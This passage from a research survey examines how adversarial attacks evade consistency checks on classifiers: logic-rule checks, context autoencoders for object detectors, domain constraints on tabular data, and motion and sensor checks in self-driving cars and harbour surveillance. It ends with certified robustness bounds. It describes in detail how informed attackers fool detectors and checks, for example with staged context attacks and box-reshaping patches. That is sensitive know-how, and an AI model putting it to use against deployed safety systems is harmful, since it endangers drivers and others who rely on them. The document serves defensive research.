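The drop from 88.9% to 39.3% could come from the attacker's knowledge of the rules or from access to the parameters. To help separate the two, Melacci and colleagues also ran standard attacks that use the parameters but ignore the rules. APGD-CE, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, pushes the picture towards any wrong class. APGD-T is similar but tries nine chosen wrong classes in turn. The table shows accuracy on the animal photographs for the five networks with a rule check, again counting rejected attacks as correct.

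| Network with a rule check | Informed attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler, no rules in training | 49.8% | 43.3% | 97.0% |
| Simpler, rules in training | 56.8% | 47.8% | 97.7% |
| Simpler, rules weighted heavily in training | 57.5% | 45.8% | 98.1% |
| Better-tuned, no rules in training | 39.3% | 36.8% | 90.0% |
| Better-tuned, rules in training | 60.7% | 66.6% | 97.3% |

On four of the five networks, APGD-CE did more damage than the attack designed to evade the check, so the informed attack was evidently not close to the strongest possible. Adding the violation score to APGD-CE would be an obvious improvement. Until someone tries this, the figures for the informed attacker are best read as generous upper bounds on robustness.

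APGD-CE succeeded because it made the network very confident of the wrong class. Melacci and colleagues found that the resulting pictures often lay in regions where the outputs are paired, so the attributes changed along with the animal and the violation score stayed low. The check caught nearly all the pictures from APGD-T, although APGD-T was the most damaging attack on the same networks when they had no check. Testing only APGD-T would therefore have made the check look almost perfect.

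On CIFAR-100, the informed attack did the most damage to every checked network, though sometimes by a small margin. The better-tuned network that used rules in both training and checking scored 37.6% under the informed attack and 37.8% under APGD-CE. Most of the attacker's advantage in these experiments came from access to the parameters, and knowing the rules added little.

### Rejecting inputs without rules

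Melacci and colleagues compared the rule check with Neural Rejection, which uses no rules and rejects a picture if its internal features are too far from those of the training examples. On the better-tuned animal network, Neural Rejection scored 98.6% on clean pictures, 91.0% against the uninformed attacker and 37.3% against the informed one. The rule check, on the network trained without rules, scored 92.7%, 88.9% and 39.3%. The two gave similar protection, but the rule check rejected many more harmless pictures.

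The comparison favors Neural Rejection in one way, because the informed attack was designed to satisfy the rules and not to evade Neural Rejection. But it also favors the rules. The networks that most clearly beat Neural Rejection were trained on the rules and also used the check, whereas Melacci and colleagues combined Neural Rejection only with networks that were not trained on the rules. Adding Neural Rejection to a network trained on the rules would have shown how much the check itself contributes.

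### Missing and false rules

Melacci and colleagues tested whether more rules make the check better. Using the animals dataset, they removed the rules that mention "mammal", those that mention "bird", or both, and retrained the networks each time. Larger sets of rules gave better results against the uninformed attacker, but there was no clear trend against the informed one. The informed attacker could satisfy a long list of rules about as well as a short one, so a developer can't count on making the check secure by writing more rules of the same kind.

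They also corrupted the rules by altering four, adding four false ones, or loosening four so that, for instance, an animal that had to be a zebra could also be a tiger. The check became less effective against the uninformed attacker, but it still helped because it adds up the penalties from all the rules and the correct rules outweigh the others. Training on false rules did more harm than using them in the check. Whether the rules were true or false made little difference for the informed attacker.

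### A context check and an attack designed for it

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes SCEME, a context check for object detectors, which find and label every object in a picture. If an attacker makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the scene may still contain a zebra crossing and a stop line, which seldom appear beside a speed limit sign.

SCEME protects Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain objects and then labels each region. The check works as follows:

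1. It links every region to every other region and to the scene as a whole. Small network components called gated recurrent units pass information along the links and decide how much of it each region should absorb.
2. For each region, it combines the region's own features with the values of these gates. The result, called a context profile, describes both the object's appearance and how the object relates to its surroundings.
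3. It passes the profile to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. There is one autoencoder for each category of object, and each has trained only on profiles from that category.
4. If the autoencoder for the predicted category rebuilds the profile badly, the system flags the region.

Li and colleagues report a ROC-AUC above 0.95 in most cases. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region gets a higher error than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Their attacker knows all of Faster R-CNN's parameters, and they call the attack "strong white-box". But the attacker perturbs a single object or background region and does not try to fool the autoencoders.

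A year later, a team from the same university that included Li tried to break SCEME. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, start from a joint objective:

minimise L_cls + αL_recon, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L_cls is low when the detector gives the labels the attacker wants, and L_recon is low when the autoencoders rebuild all the profiles well. This attack has the same form as the one on the rule check, but uses the reconstruction error instead of the violation score.

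Yin and colleagues could not minimise this expression directly. The choice of autoencoder depends on the predicted category, which changes during the attack, and the autoencoders are separate from the detector, so gradients don't flow between them. They therefore split the attack into three stages. The attack first perturbs the picture until the detector gives the false label. It then keeps the picture fixed and adjusts the context profiles until the autoencoders reconstruct them well. Finally, it perturbs the picture again so that the detector produces both the false label and the adjusted profiles.

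The total perturbation had an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, slightly above the usual 8. The system flagged a picture if any region exceeded the threshold, which rejected 10% of clean pictures. Yin and colleagues tested attacks meant to make the detector miscategorize an object, miss an object, or detect one where there is only background. They used two public datasets of everyday scenes, PASCAL VOC and the more crowded MS COCO.

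The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the detector and the share of those that evaded SCEME. The last three columns show the product of the two, which is the overall success rate, for an attacker with full knowledge, a gray-box attacker, and an ordinary attacker who ignores SCEME.

| Dataset and goal | Fooled the detector | Then evaded SCEME | Overall, full knowledge | Overall, gray-box | Overall, ignoring SCEME |
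|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, wrong category | 88.63% | 90.51% | 80% | 81% | 19% |
| VOC, hiding | 98.57% | 87.20% | 86% | 74% | 30% |
| VOC, appearing | 68.20% | 96.39% | 66% | 66% | 39% |
| COCO, wrong category | 86.90% | 83.67% | 73% | 64% | 11% |
| COCO, hiding | 90.82% | 75.52% | 69% | 69% | 11% |
| COCO, appearing | 66.36% | 86.08% | 57% | 52% | 15% |

SCEME stopped most attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but only a minority of those that were. It still made attacks harder. The ordinary attack made the unprotected detector choose the wrong category 97% of the time on VOC and 93% on COCO, while the informed attack beat the protected system 80% and 73% of the time. Across all six cases, the difference was 13 to 29 percentage points. But the informed attack used only ten steps in its first stage and one in each of the others, so an attack with more steps would probably do better.

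The gray-box attacker knows how SCEME works but trains a substitute detector and substitute autoencoders on other images of the same kind. This attacker evaded SCEME about as often as the attacker with full knowledge. When the gray-box attack did worse overall, it was because it fooled the detector less often. Two systems trained on similar scenes seem to learn similar patterns of normal context, so an attacker gains little from having access to the original.

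Two of Yin and colleagues' examples show consistent but wrong outputs in a street scene. When the attack made the detector label a car as a television, the detector also labelled part of the car park as a table. When the attack made it label a car as a bicycle, it also detected a person on top of the bicycle. Nobody had specified the table or the person; the attack produced them because they lowered the reconstruction error.

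SCEME was more effective when the attacker could change only the target object. On VOC, this restriction cut the attacker's overall success rate from 80% to 59% for attacks that changed an object's category, and from 66% to 33% for attacks that made an object appear. Attacks that hid an object still succeeded 79% of the time, because a missing object seldom makes a scene implausible. Attacks also tended to fail more often in pictures with many objects, presumably because the attacker had to keep more objects consistent. A sticker on a road sign can't turn a zebra crossing into something else, so a context check may be more useful against physical attacks than against changes to the whole picture.

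### Choosing false labels that fit together

The attack on SCEME finds a plausible context by following gradients. An attacker can also plan one in advance. In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) do this with data on how often objects appear together and on their relative positions and sizes. They compute the perturbation on their own networks and apply it to detectors they can't inspect. Planning the context raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

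None of the detectors in those experiments ran an explicit context check, so the attacker did not have to make the outputs consistent. A plausible reason for the improvement is that modern detectors use the surroundings to identify objects, so a false boat is easier to produce if the attacker also produces false water. In such cases, a consistent wrong output may take less effort than an inconsistent one, and requiring consistency would then hinder the attacker very little.

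In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) added an explicit check to the target system. The check accepts a list of objects only if every pair of labels has occurred together in some training picture. A developer can make it stricter by requiring each pair to have occurred more than a chosen number of times. Although the check comes from data, it is equivalent to written rules of the form "A implies not B", one for each pair that never occurred together.

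The attacker in this study knows which pairs of labels the check allows but not which detector it protects, and can submit only one picture, with no feedback. The attacker first picks a false label for one object, such as "boat" for a crosswalk. A stop sign elsewhere in the scene would reveal the attack, so the attacker also plans to change that object's label to "water". Usually several plans satisfy the check. The attacker picks the one most likely to work, using a second table, prepared in advance, that estimates how often each label can be changed to each other label within the budget. The attacker then carries out the plan with an ordinary attack.

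Cai and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the chosen object gets the false label and the check finds no forbidden pair. By this measure, their single-attempt attack did much better than attacks that ignored context. On VOC, it matched a rival method that could query the target and revise its plan, with five queries against a known detector or three against an unknown one. Knowing the rules can therefore help an attacker a good deal, even without the network's parameters.

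### Steering several classifiers at once

In Melacci and colleagues' experiments, the networks produce all their labels from shared features. When the labels come from separate models, an attacker has to change some models' answers without changing others'. Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) study this problem for a different purpose in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*. They want people to be able to alter a profile picture so that one classifier can't infer something private, while others that use the picture still work.

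For linear classifiers, which make their decision from a weighted sum of the pixels, they can find the smallest suitable perturbation exactly. Let classifier i have weights wᵢ and offset bᵢ, and let yᵢ be 1 or −1 according to the true answer. The perturbation δ must satisfy

yᵢ(wᵢ·(x + δ) + bᵢ) ≤ 0 for each classifier under attack, and

yᵢ(wᵢ·(x + δ) + bᵢ) > 0 for each classifier to be preserved.

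All these conditions are linear, so linear programming can find the smallest δ under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. If the conditions describe a consistent wrong output, the size of this δ is the distance to that output. This distance is harder to compute for a deep network.

Belavadi and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with three classifiers, for "zero", "even" and "five or more". They attacked "zero" and "five or more" while preserving "even". The accuracy of "five or more" fell from 88.5% to below 20%, the classifier for "zero" no longer recognised any zeros, and "even" became slightly more accurate. If the attack works on both targets for a picture of a 0, the three outputs become "not zero", "even" and "five or more". These are the correct outputs for a 6 or an 8, so a rule check would find nothing wrong. However, the perturbations had no fixed size limit, and some were easy to see.

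They also attacked deep networks that classify faces. They trained separate networks for gender, glasses and age on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 pictures at an ℓ2 budget of 4, after 200 steps.

| Attack | Gender | Glasses | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.76% | 98.69% | 85.7% |
| Ordinary attack on gender | 3.73% | 88.42% | 64.05% |
| Attack gender, preserve glasses and age | 17.32% | 99.3% | 91.74% |
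| Attack gender and glasses, preserve age | 47.33% | 28.0% | 97.28% |

The ordinary attack on gender also disturbed the other two networks. Such side effects could help a rule check, because an attacker who doesn't control them may break a rule by accident. The planned attack removed these side effects and made the preserved networks more accurate than they had been on clean pictures, because it pushed them towards the right answers.

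Controlling more networks made the attack less effective. When the attack targeted the gender network and tried to preserve the outputs of two others, the gender network was right about 17% of the time, compared with 4% under the ordinary attack. When the attack had two targets, the gender network was right about 47% of the time, which is close to chance. Belavadi and colleagues gave every goal the same fixed weight and didn't look for a better balance, so a more carefully tuned attack might have controlled the networks better. But the result supports the idea that separate auxiliary models make attacks harder.

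Belavadi and colleagues did not test a rule check, and the concepts they used, such as glasses and gender, are only loosely related. An octagonal outline is part of what makes a stop sign, so a network's answer about the outline may be harder to change, particularly if the system first removes everything else from the picture, as KEMLP does. An informed attack on a system like KEMLP, using gradients from all the detectors, would be a more direct test.

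### From learned context to written rules

Yin and colleagues expected their attack to work whenever neural networks both extract the context and check it. The second stage of the attack slightly adjusts the context profiles so that the autoencoders accept them, exploiting the mistakes an autoencoder can make about what is normal. In a rule check, a network supplies the labels but a fixed formula compares them. The formula makes no such mistakes, so the attacker has to change the labels.

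Written rules can also be stricter than context checks. Almost any two objects may share a street, so a context check has to tolerate unusual scenes, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. A stop sign, however, is always an octagon, so a rule can require that shape. If a developer has a reliable octagon detector, an attacker has to fool it to pass off a false stop sign, and changing the rest of the scene won't help.

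On the other hand, a formula is easier to attack in one respect, because its violation score is a short polynomial with a simple gradient. Yin and colleagues had to work around a missing gradient and a choice of autoencoder that kept changing. The pair check that Cai and colleagues defeated was already a list of written rules, and the attacker satisfied it by looking up which pairs were allowed. Making the check strict isn't enough either, as the failure of Verma and Swami's error-correcting code showed.

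The evidence from context checks therefore applies best to rule checks whose labels come from a single network, and the results of Melacci and colleagues agree with it. It applies less well to checks that compare separate models that process different parts of the image. For those checks, the closest evidence is still the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on a pair of networks that performed the same task.

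### Can the rules stay secret?

Melacci and colleagues accept that an informed attacker can defeat their check, but argue that real attackers will often not know the rules. They leave open how hard it would be to infer the rules. Ciravegna (2025), a member of the original team, presents the same experiments and argument in *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning*.

The results for uninformed attacks give this reply some support. The better-tuned animal network, trained with the rules and given a check, correctly classified or rejected 98.3% of them, compared with 76.7% for the same network without the check. An attacker who gets only one attempt and uses a bought or copied standard attack may well fail.

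The rules in these experiments are easy to look up, though. The animal rules come from a benchmark in a 1980s programming textbook, and the CIFAR-100 hierarchy comes with the dataset. A company's private rules about its own products or machines would be safer, but a leaked rule is difficult to replace because it describes facts that the operator can't change as easily as a password.

An attacker also doesn't need to know which rules the developer chose. If the rules are true, the network's outputs for a real photograph of an ostrich satisfy them when those outputs are all correct. An attacker with the parameters can run such a photograph through the network, record all the outputs, and perturb the albatross photograph until its outputs match. The perturbed image will then satisfy every rule that the ostrich photograph satisfies. Without the parameters, the attacker would need a substitute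 network that predicts similar attributes, and the gray-box results on SCEME suggest that a substitute can be good enough.

The rules are also hard to keep secret if attackers can query the system. From each rejection, they learn that a particular combination of labels broke a rule, or came close enough to exceed the threshold. An operator can slow them down by limiting queries or by giving the same vague response to every failure. Neither precaution helps against the attack by Cai and colleagues, which needs no queries once the attacker has a good guess at which objects belong together.

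## Checks against data constraints, motion and other sensors

An attacker who knows the rules can often alter a photograph to satisfy them, because pixels are easy to change. Satisfying the rules may be harder when the check uses information from outside the classifier, such as a car's speed sensor or the time a boat needs to reach a harbour.

Such a check may do well because the perturbation can't alter some of the evidence the check uses, in which case a better search won't help the attacker. It may also do well because the attack was too weak. If so, more computing time will erase the gain. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can compare the result with what happens when the same attacker searches for longer and when the attacker also controls the extra evidence.

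### Rules about the input

Each record in tabular data, such as a loan application or the summary of an internet connection, has named features. The rules here apply to the features themselves. TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data over the internet, and only TCP connections have TCP flags, so a record of a UDP connection with TCP flags describes a connection that can't exist.

Call the set of rules Ω. The attacker needs a δ such that

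‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the top class of x + δ is not c, and x + δ satisfies Ω.

The last condition replaces the limit on the violation score, which an attacker can meet by fooling the network further. Ordinary code can check whether a record satisfies Ω from the record alone, so there is no second network to fool. But this check does not use the network's output, so a record can satisfy every rule and still be misclassified.

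Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how much such rules help on two datasets. NSL-KDD, which derives from a 1999 collection, contains records of benign internet traffic and four kinds of attack. The other dataset describes 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate web pages. To keep the computation manageable, Sheatsley and colleagues reduced the records to 11 features for NSL-KDD and 10 for the phishing dataset.

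Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules with Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each one that some real record breaks. Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, and the four possible rules "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". A record with neither feature eliminates the first rule, and a record with both eliminates the last. The two remaining rules together require A and B to have the same value. For numerical features, they first grouped the values into ranges. They used the most permissive rules that the method can learn, to restrict the attacker as little as possible. This produced 5,330 rules for the traffic data and 1,995 for the phishing data.

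Some of the learned rules are facts about the protocols, such as the rule that a rejected connection transfers no data. Others describe only the attacks in the dataset, so new traffic could break them without being adversarially perturbed. This was rare in the test data, where rules learned from the training records alone rejected 1.7% of the traffic records and 0.45% of the phishing records. Both rates are far below the 10% false rejection rate that Melacci and colleagues accepted for their image checks.

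### How much enforcement restored

The attacker in these experiments knew all the classifier's parameters. Up to 82% of the records that PGD produced broke at least one rule. Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair the invalid records with a logic solver that could change up to a fifth of the features. They counted any record that stayed invalid as correctly classified. Enforcing the rules this way restored up to 34% of the classifier's accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing data.

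Much of that gain seems to come from a poor match between the attack and the data. PGD changes nearly every feature a little, which breaks many rules that link features. The solver then repaired the records without regard to the classifier, so a repair could undo the attack, and the classifier labelled many repaired records correctly again. The solver could not repair about 40% of the phishing records within the limit.

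A second attack by Sheatsley and colleagues changes the one feature that most influences the answer at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, and the solver could repair almost all of those. With PGD, nearly 60% broke a rule. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that constrained data is naturally more robust than images. The figures of 82% and 34% are weak support for this, because they describe an attack that wasn't designed to obey the rules.

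### An attack that looks for valid records

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, built the rules into the attack from the start. In their loan data, for example, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. They turn this into the penalty

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

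When two constraints are joined by "or", their combined penalty is the smaller of the two penalties, and when they are joined by "and", it is the sum. An altered application with a 40-month term and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 scores 6, with 4 for the term and 2 for the accounts, while a valid application scores zero. An attacker can follow the gradient of this violation score for inputs, just as with the violation score for outputs.

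The attack, CAA, has two stages:

1. A gradient attack raises the classifier's error while lowering the penalty. It halves its step size when progress stalls, and it recalculates any feature that the rules define as a function of others. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.
2. If that fails, a genetic search takes over. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects for a wrong answer, a small change and few broken rules. This stage needs no gradient.

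Simonetto and colleagues tested five types of neural network on four datasets, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or traffic from hijacked computers (botnets). The table shows robust accuracy on that class. An attack that produced an invalid record counts as a failed attack.

| Dataset | Rules linking features | Clean accuracy | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
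|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 49.5% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| Loan applications | 10 | 66.4–69.5% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 0.4% |
| Intensive-care records | 30 | 72.3–79.7% | 45.9% | 60.9% | 50.3% | 63.8% | 5.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 40.8% | 95.3% | 0.0% |

The loan data is the strongest evidence against the idea that valid inputs are safe. The attacker couldn't change the 19 features that the lender controls, and an attack counted as successful only if it produced a valid application. Four of the five networks still fell below 8%, so they evidently misclassified many valid applications that were close to the original ones.

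### Did the rules protect the botnet detectors?

The botnet results look much better for the rules. There are 360 rules, two of which link 90 features each, and the gradient stage of the attack never fooled any of the five networks. Three networks also stayed at 94% or above after the genetic search.

But that search ran for only 100 rounds. When Simonetto and colleagues ran it for 1,000, RLN's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 0.0% and VIME's from 40.8% to 0.2%, so the shorter attack had been too weak for these two networks. The rules did slow the attack enough to hinder an attacker with little time. At 100 rounds, removing the largest group of rules cut VIME's accuracy from 40.8% to 2.4%.

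TabTransformer and STG kept about 95% accuracy even after 1,000 rounds. The rules don't explain STG's result, because its accuracy stayed at 95.3% whichever group of rules Simonetto and colleagues removed, and even when they enforced only a tenth of the largest group and no other rules. STG learns to ignore many features, so it may depend on ones the attacker can't change, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

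A stronger attack could probably lower accuracy on other datasets too. On the loan data, STG's accuracy was 38.5% at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. Every perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so STG's worst-case accuracy at a budget of 5 can't be above 38.5%.

Adversarial training sometimes did far more than the rules. It raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the loan data from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%, with the same rules in force. VIME only reached 10.4%. (These figures cover a single class, and a network that put every record in that class would score 100%, so the highest scores need a look at the other class before anyone celebrates.)

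*TabularBench*, a benchmark by the same team (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), uses the attack to evaluate more than 200 models and adds a fifth dataset, on malware, with 24,222 features and seven rules. For networks with ordinary training, robustness against attacks that ignore the rules didn't predict robustness against attacks that obey them. A developer who tests only with a standard attack may therefore choose the wrong network.

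All the malware detectors in *TabularBench* kept an accuracy of at least 92% under attack. This could be because few valid attacks exist, or because the search failed to find them among 24,222 features. Given what happened to RLN on the botnet data, a much longer search would be worth running before crediting the rules with this robustness.

### Comparing what an object is with how it moves

In video, a consistency check can use an object's motion. A self-driving car's software assigns each object a class and a track, which is the sequence of boxes it draws around the object across frames. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks the class against the track. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, predicts the class from the boxes alone. If its prediction differs from the class the car's software assigned,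 PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs only about five frames, or a sixth of a second of ordinary video.

PercepGuard is closer to a context check than to a rule check because it learns patterns of motion from data. Man and colleagues point out that no fixed rule describes how a car moves the way KEMLP's rules describe a stop sign. On real driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of objects. At that rate, a car that passes 200 objects on a busy street would get about ten false alarms, so it couldn't brake for each one.

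The main attack makes the detector label a car as a person, which could cause the vehicle behind to brake hard on a motorway. The attacker knows every parameter and covers part of the car with an adversarial patch, a square that can contain any colours. The frames are 416 by 416 pixels. In the table, "caught" is the share of misclassified cars that PercepGuard flagged, and "overall success" is the share of all cars that were misclassified and not flagged.

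| Width of patch | Caught, attacker ignores PercepGuard | Caught, attacker targets PercepGuard | Overall success, attacker targets PercepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.63% | 98.74% | 0.92% |
| 40 pixels | 100% | 90.33% | 7.78% |
| 60 pixels | 100% | 85.67% | 12.55% |

The informed attacker evades the check by changing the shape of the box as well as the label. People are tall and narrow, so the patch makes the detector label the car a person and draw a tall, narrow box around it. The patch can change both the label and the box because the detector computes both from the same pixels. The attacker can't easily move the box elsewhere, though, because the patch has to stay on the car.

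That last limit is real, but the 85.67% figure may still make the defence look stronger than it is. The attack ran for at most 1,000 steps. It also added its two goals together with fixed weights, a weakness that Bryniarski and colleagues had found in earlier attacks on detectors.

### Giving the attacker more sensors

Man and colleagues then added two measurements not taken from the camera, the car's speed and the other object's speed relative to the car. If the car is travelling at 60 miles per hour and the object ahead stays at the same distance, the object isn't a pedestrian, however tall and narrow its box is.

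They tested this version in a driving simulator, using the largest patch, against attackers who could also falsify other sensors' readings. The lidar supplied the relative speed, and a sensor in the vehicle supplied the vehicle's own speed.

| What the attacker controls | Caught | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.33% |
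| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Man and colleagues credit the extra measurements for the rise from the earlier 85.67% to the 99.35% in the first row. However, the earlier figure comes from real videos and the new one from a simulator, where the basic system also had a higher false alarm rate of 8%. The rows are easier to compare with each other because they use the same check and videos. The attacker's success rises from 0.6% to 24.76% when the patch can alter the speeds, which is good evidence that the protection in the first row came from data the patch couldn't alter.

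In the last row, PercepGuard caught 72.74% of the misclassified cars even though the attacker controlled every source of evidence. Either the patch couldn't reshape the boxes enough or the attack failed to find the best combination. A stronger attack might well do better.

The lidar added little. An object's box grows as the object comes closer, so the camera already provides most of what the lidar measures about relative speed. A second sensor adds the most when it measures something the first can't, such as the car's own speed. That speed is also hard to falsify, because the known attack needs a device within a few centimetres of the sensor.

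### Tests on real vehicles

Man and colleagues also attacked a moving vehicle with patches shown on a monitor or projected. PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks, some of which were adaptive. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 85% to 99%.

*VOGUES* describes a related defence that tracks the parts of an object and checks that they behave consistently over time. It caught 96.78% of attacks on average, with 3.29% false alarms. Adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on fooling object trackers, a far larger increase than Carlini and Wagner found for detectors on photographs. Needing such strong perturbations is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to print them or project them onto a car in traffic.

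Yu, Li and colleagues drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours to test PhySense, a system that detects and corrects wrong labels. It had detected more than 99% of errors on recorded and simulated data, and it did slightly worse on the road because objects sometimes blocked one another. The vehicle's paths with and without PhySense differed by less than three centimetres on average in each direction. This is a useful measure of how much a check affects normal driving, but it doesn't show how well PhySense would work against someone trying to evade it.

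### When the second sensor is also under attack

Lidar is no more trustworthy than a camera if an attacker can reach it, because laser pulses aimed at the sensor can make it detect a car that isn't there. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes 3D-TC2, which uses earlier motion to predict where objects should be and flags those that don't match. The paper reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall (the share of fakes found) of 91% for fake cars.

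3D-TC2 did less well in a later comparison. Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems*, report that their own method raised 1.7 to 2 times as many true alarms as earlier methods, including 3D-TC2, and far fewer false ones. Since no method can catch more than 100% of attacks, the earlier methods caught at most 59% in these tests. The two evaluations may have counted alarms differently, but a gap this large suggests that the original figures depended heavily on the attacks in the original test.

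An attacker can also fake motion without touching any sensor. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern that looks different from each angle, so the detector's estimate of an object's position drifts smoothly as the car approaches. The error carries through to the planning software, which brakes for no reason. Because the false motion is coherent from frame to frame, a check that takes its tracks from the camera might accept it. The experiments used public datasets and no real vehicles. According to the paper, sensor fusion and consistency checks would probably reduce the problem but not remove it.

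### Objects that have to move like what they imitate

A solid object, unlike a sticker, affects both the camera's picture and the signal that a lidar or radar receives, so an attacker who builds or disguises one can alter both at once. Comparing the sensors then helps only if one of them measures something that the attacker can't practically fake.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies this problem for harbours that have to spot hostile uncrewed boats among ordinary traffic. A shore camera classifies each boat, and a radar measures its movement. Adversarial patches on the hull hid the boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, but none of 420 attempts made it look like a harmless type. A hidden boat still shows up on radar, so a simple check for radar contacts with no matching camera detection would raise the alarm.

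A physical disguise gets past both sensors, because the boat looks harmless on camera and the radar also detects a boat. Reifschneider therefore adds a check on whether the boat moves the way boats of its apparent type usually do. However the image is perturbed, the attacker can pass this check only by moving that way, which generally means a slower approach and more time in view.

The check raises a false alarm for 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats, the most plausible disguise for a fast attacker. Reifschneider treats it as a way to decide which boats deserve attention first, since some approaches would still leave the defender little warning. The evidence is also indirect, because the attacks were simulated and the tests used recorded transponder data instead of radar, which would add noise and the difficulty of matching each contact to the right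 boat on camera.

Reifschneider also tried the check with the same limits for every type of boat, which removes the link between the camera's label and the expected motion. When boats that looked recreational approached directly at moderate speed, this lowered detection by only 3 to 5 percentage points from about 95%. Most of the protection in that test came from the radar's measurement of the boat's motion, and little came from comparing that motion with the label.

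## Certified robustness from rules

A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, called the radius. It holds even against an adaptive attacker who knows the networks, the rules and their weights, as long as the perturbation stays within the radius. (KEMLP's theorem is not a proof of this kind, since it bounds average accuracy and assumes that the models err independently.)

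A developer can certify a system that uses rules by bounding each model's output over all perturbations within the radius, then evaluating the reasoning step at the worst combination of those bounds.

### Bounding one model's output

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's score with its average over many noisy copies of the picture. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and g(x) is the average score for picture x. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the average can't change far. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, use the following limits. For every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

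Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) − ε/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose a smoothed model with σ = 0.5 gives a clean picture a "stop sign" score of 0.81. For a radius of ε = 0.5, ε/σ is 1. Φ⁻¹(0.81) is about 0.88, subtracting 1 gives −0.12, and Φ(−0.12) is about 0.45, so no perturbation within the radius can push the score below about 0.45. With two possible answers, certification requires a lower bound above 0.5, so the model narrowly fails at this radius. Its largest certified radius is about 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44.

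The limits hold for any network, however fragile it was before smoothing, but they apply only to the averaged score. The developer can't average over infinitely many noisy copies, so they sample some and use a confidence limit, typically at 99.9%. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the developer can conclude only that the true share exceeds about 99.93%, which caps the certified radius of a single smoothed classifier at about 3.2σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

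Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a certificate at the given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error, so no new attack can reduce it.

### Adding an octagon detector

Suppose the system also has a smoothed octagon detector and strict rules that every stop sign is an octagon and every octagon is a stop sign. If "stop sign" and "not a stop sign" start out equally likely, the system combines the two scores by adding their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

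The combined probability rises with each score, so the worst case is when both scores are at their lower bounds. The main model's bound of 0.45 has log-odds of −0.20. If the detector's lower bound is 0.8, its log-odds are 1.39. The sum is 1.19, which corresponds to a probability of 0.766, so the system can be certified even though the main model alone can't. If the detector's lower bound is only 0.3, its log-odds are −0.85, the sum is −1.05 and the probability is 0.26, so the system can't be certified.

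The detector's lower bound must exceed 0.55 to make up for the main model's 0.45. A weak detector can also make the system lose a certificate. A main model with a bound of 0.6 would be certified alone, but combining it with a detector bound of 0.3 lowers the bound to 0.39.

The combined bound also depends on the direction of the rules. With only the rule that an octagon implies a stop sign, the bounds of 0.45 and 0.8 combine to 0.80. With only the rule that a stop sign implies an octagon, they combine to 0.40, because that rule can only count against "stop sign".

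This calculation lets the attacker drive both models to their worst values at once, including any consistent wrong output that the bounds allow, so it doesn't assume that the attacker's effects on the two models are independent. Often no single perturbation can produce both worst values, and the certificate is then more conservative than necessary.

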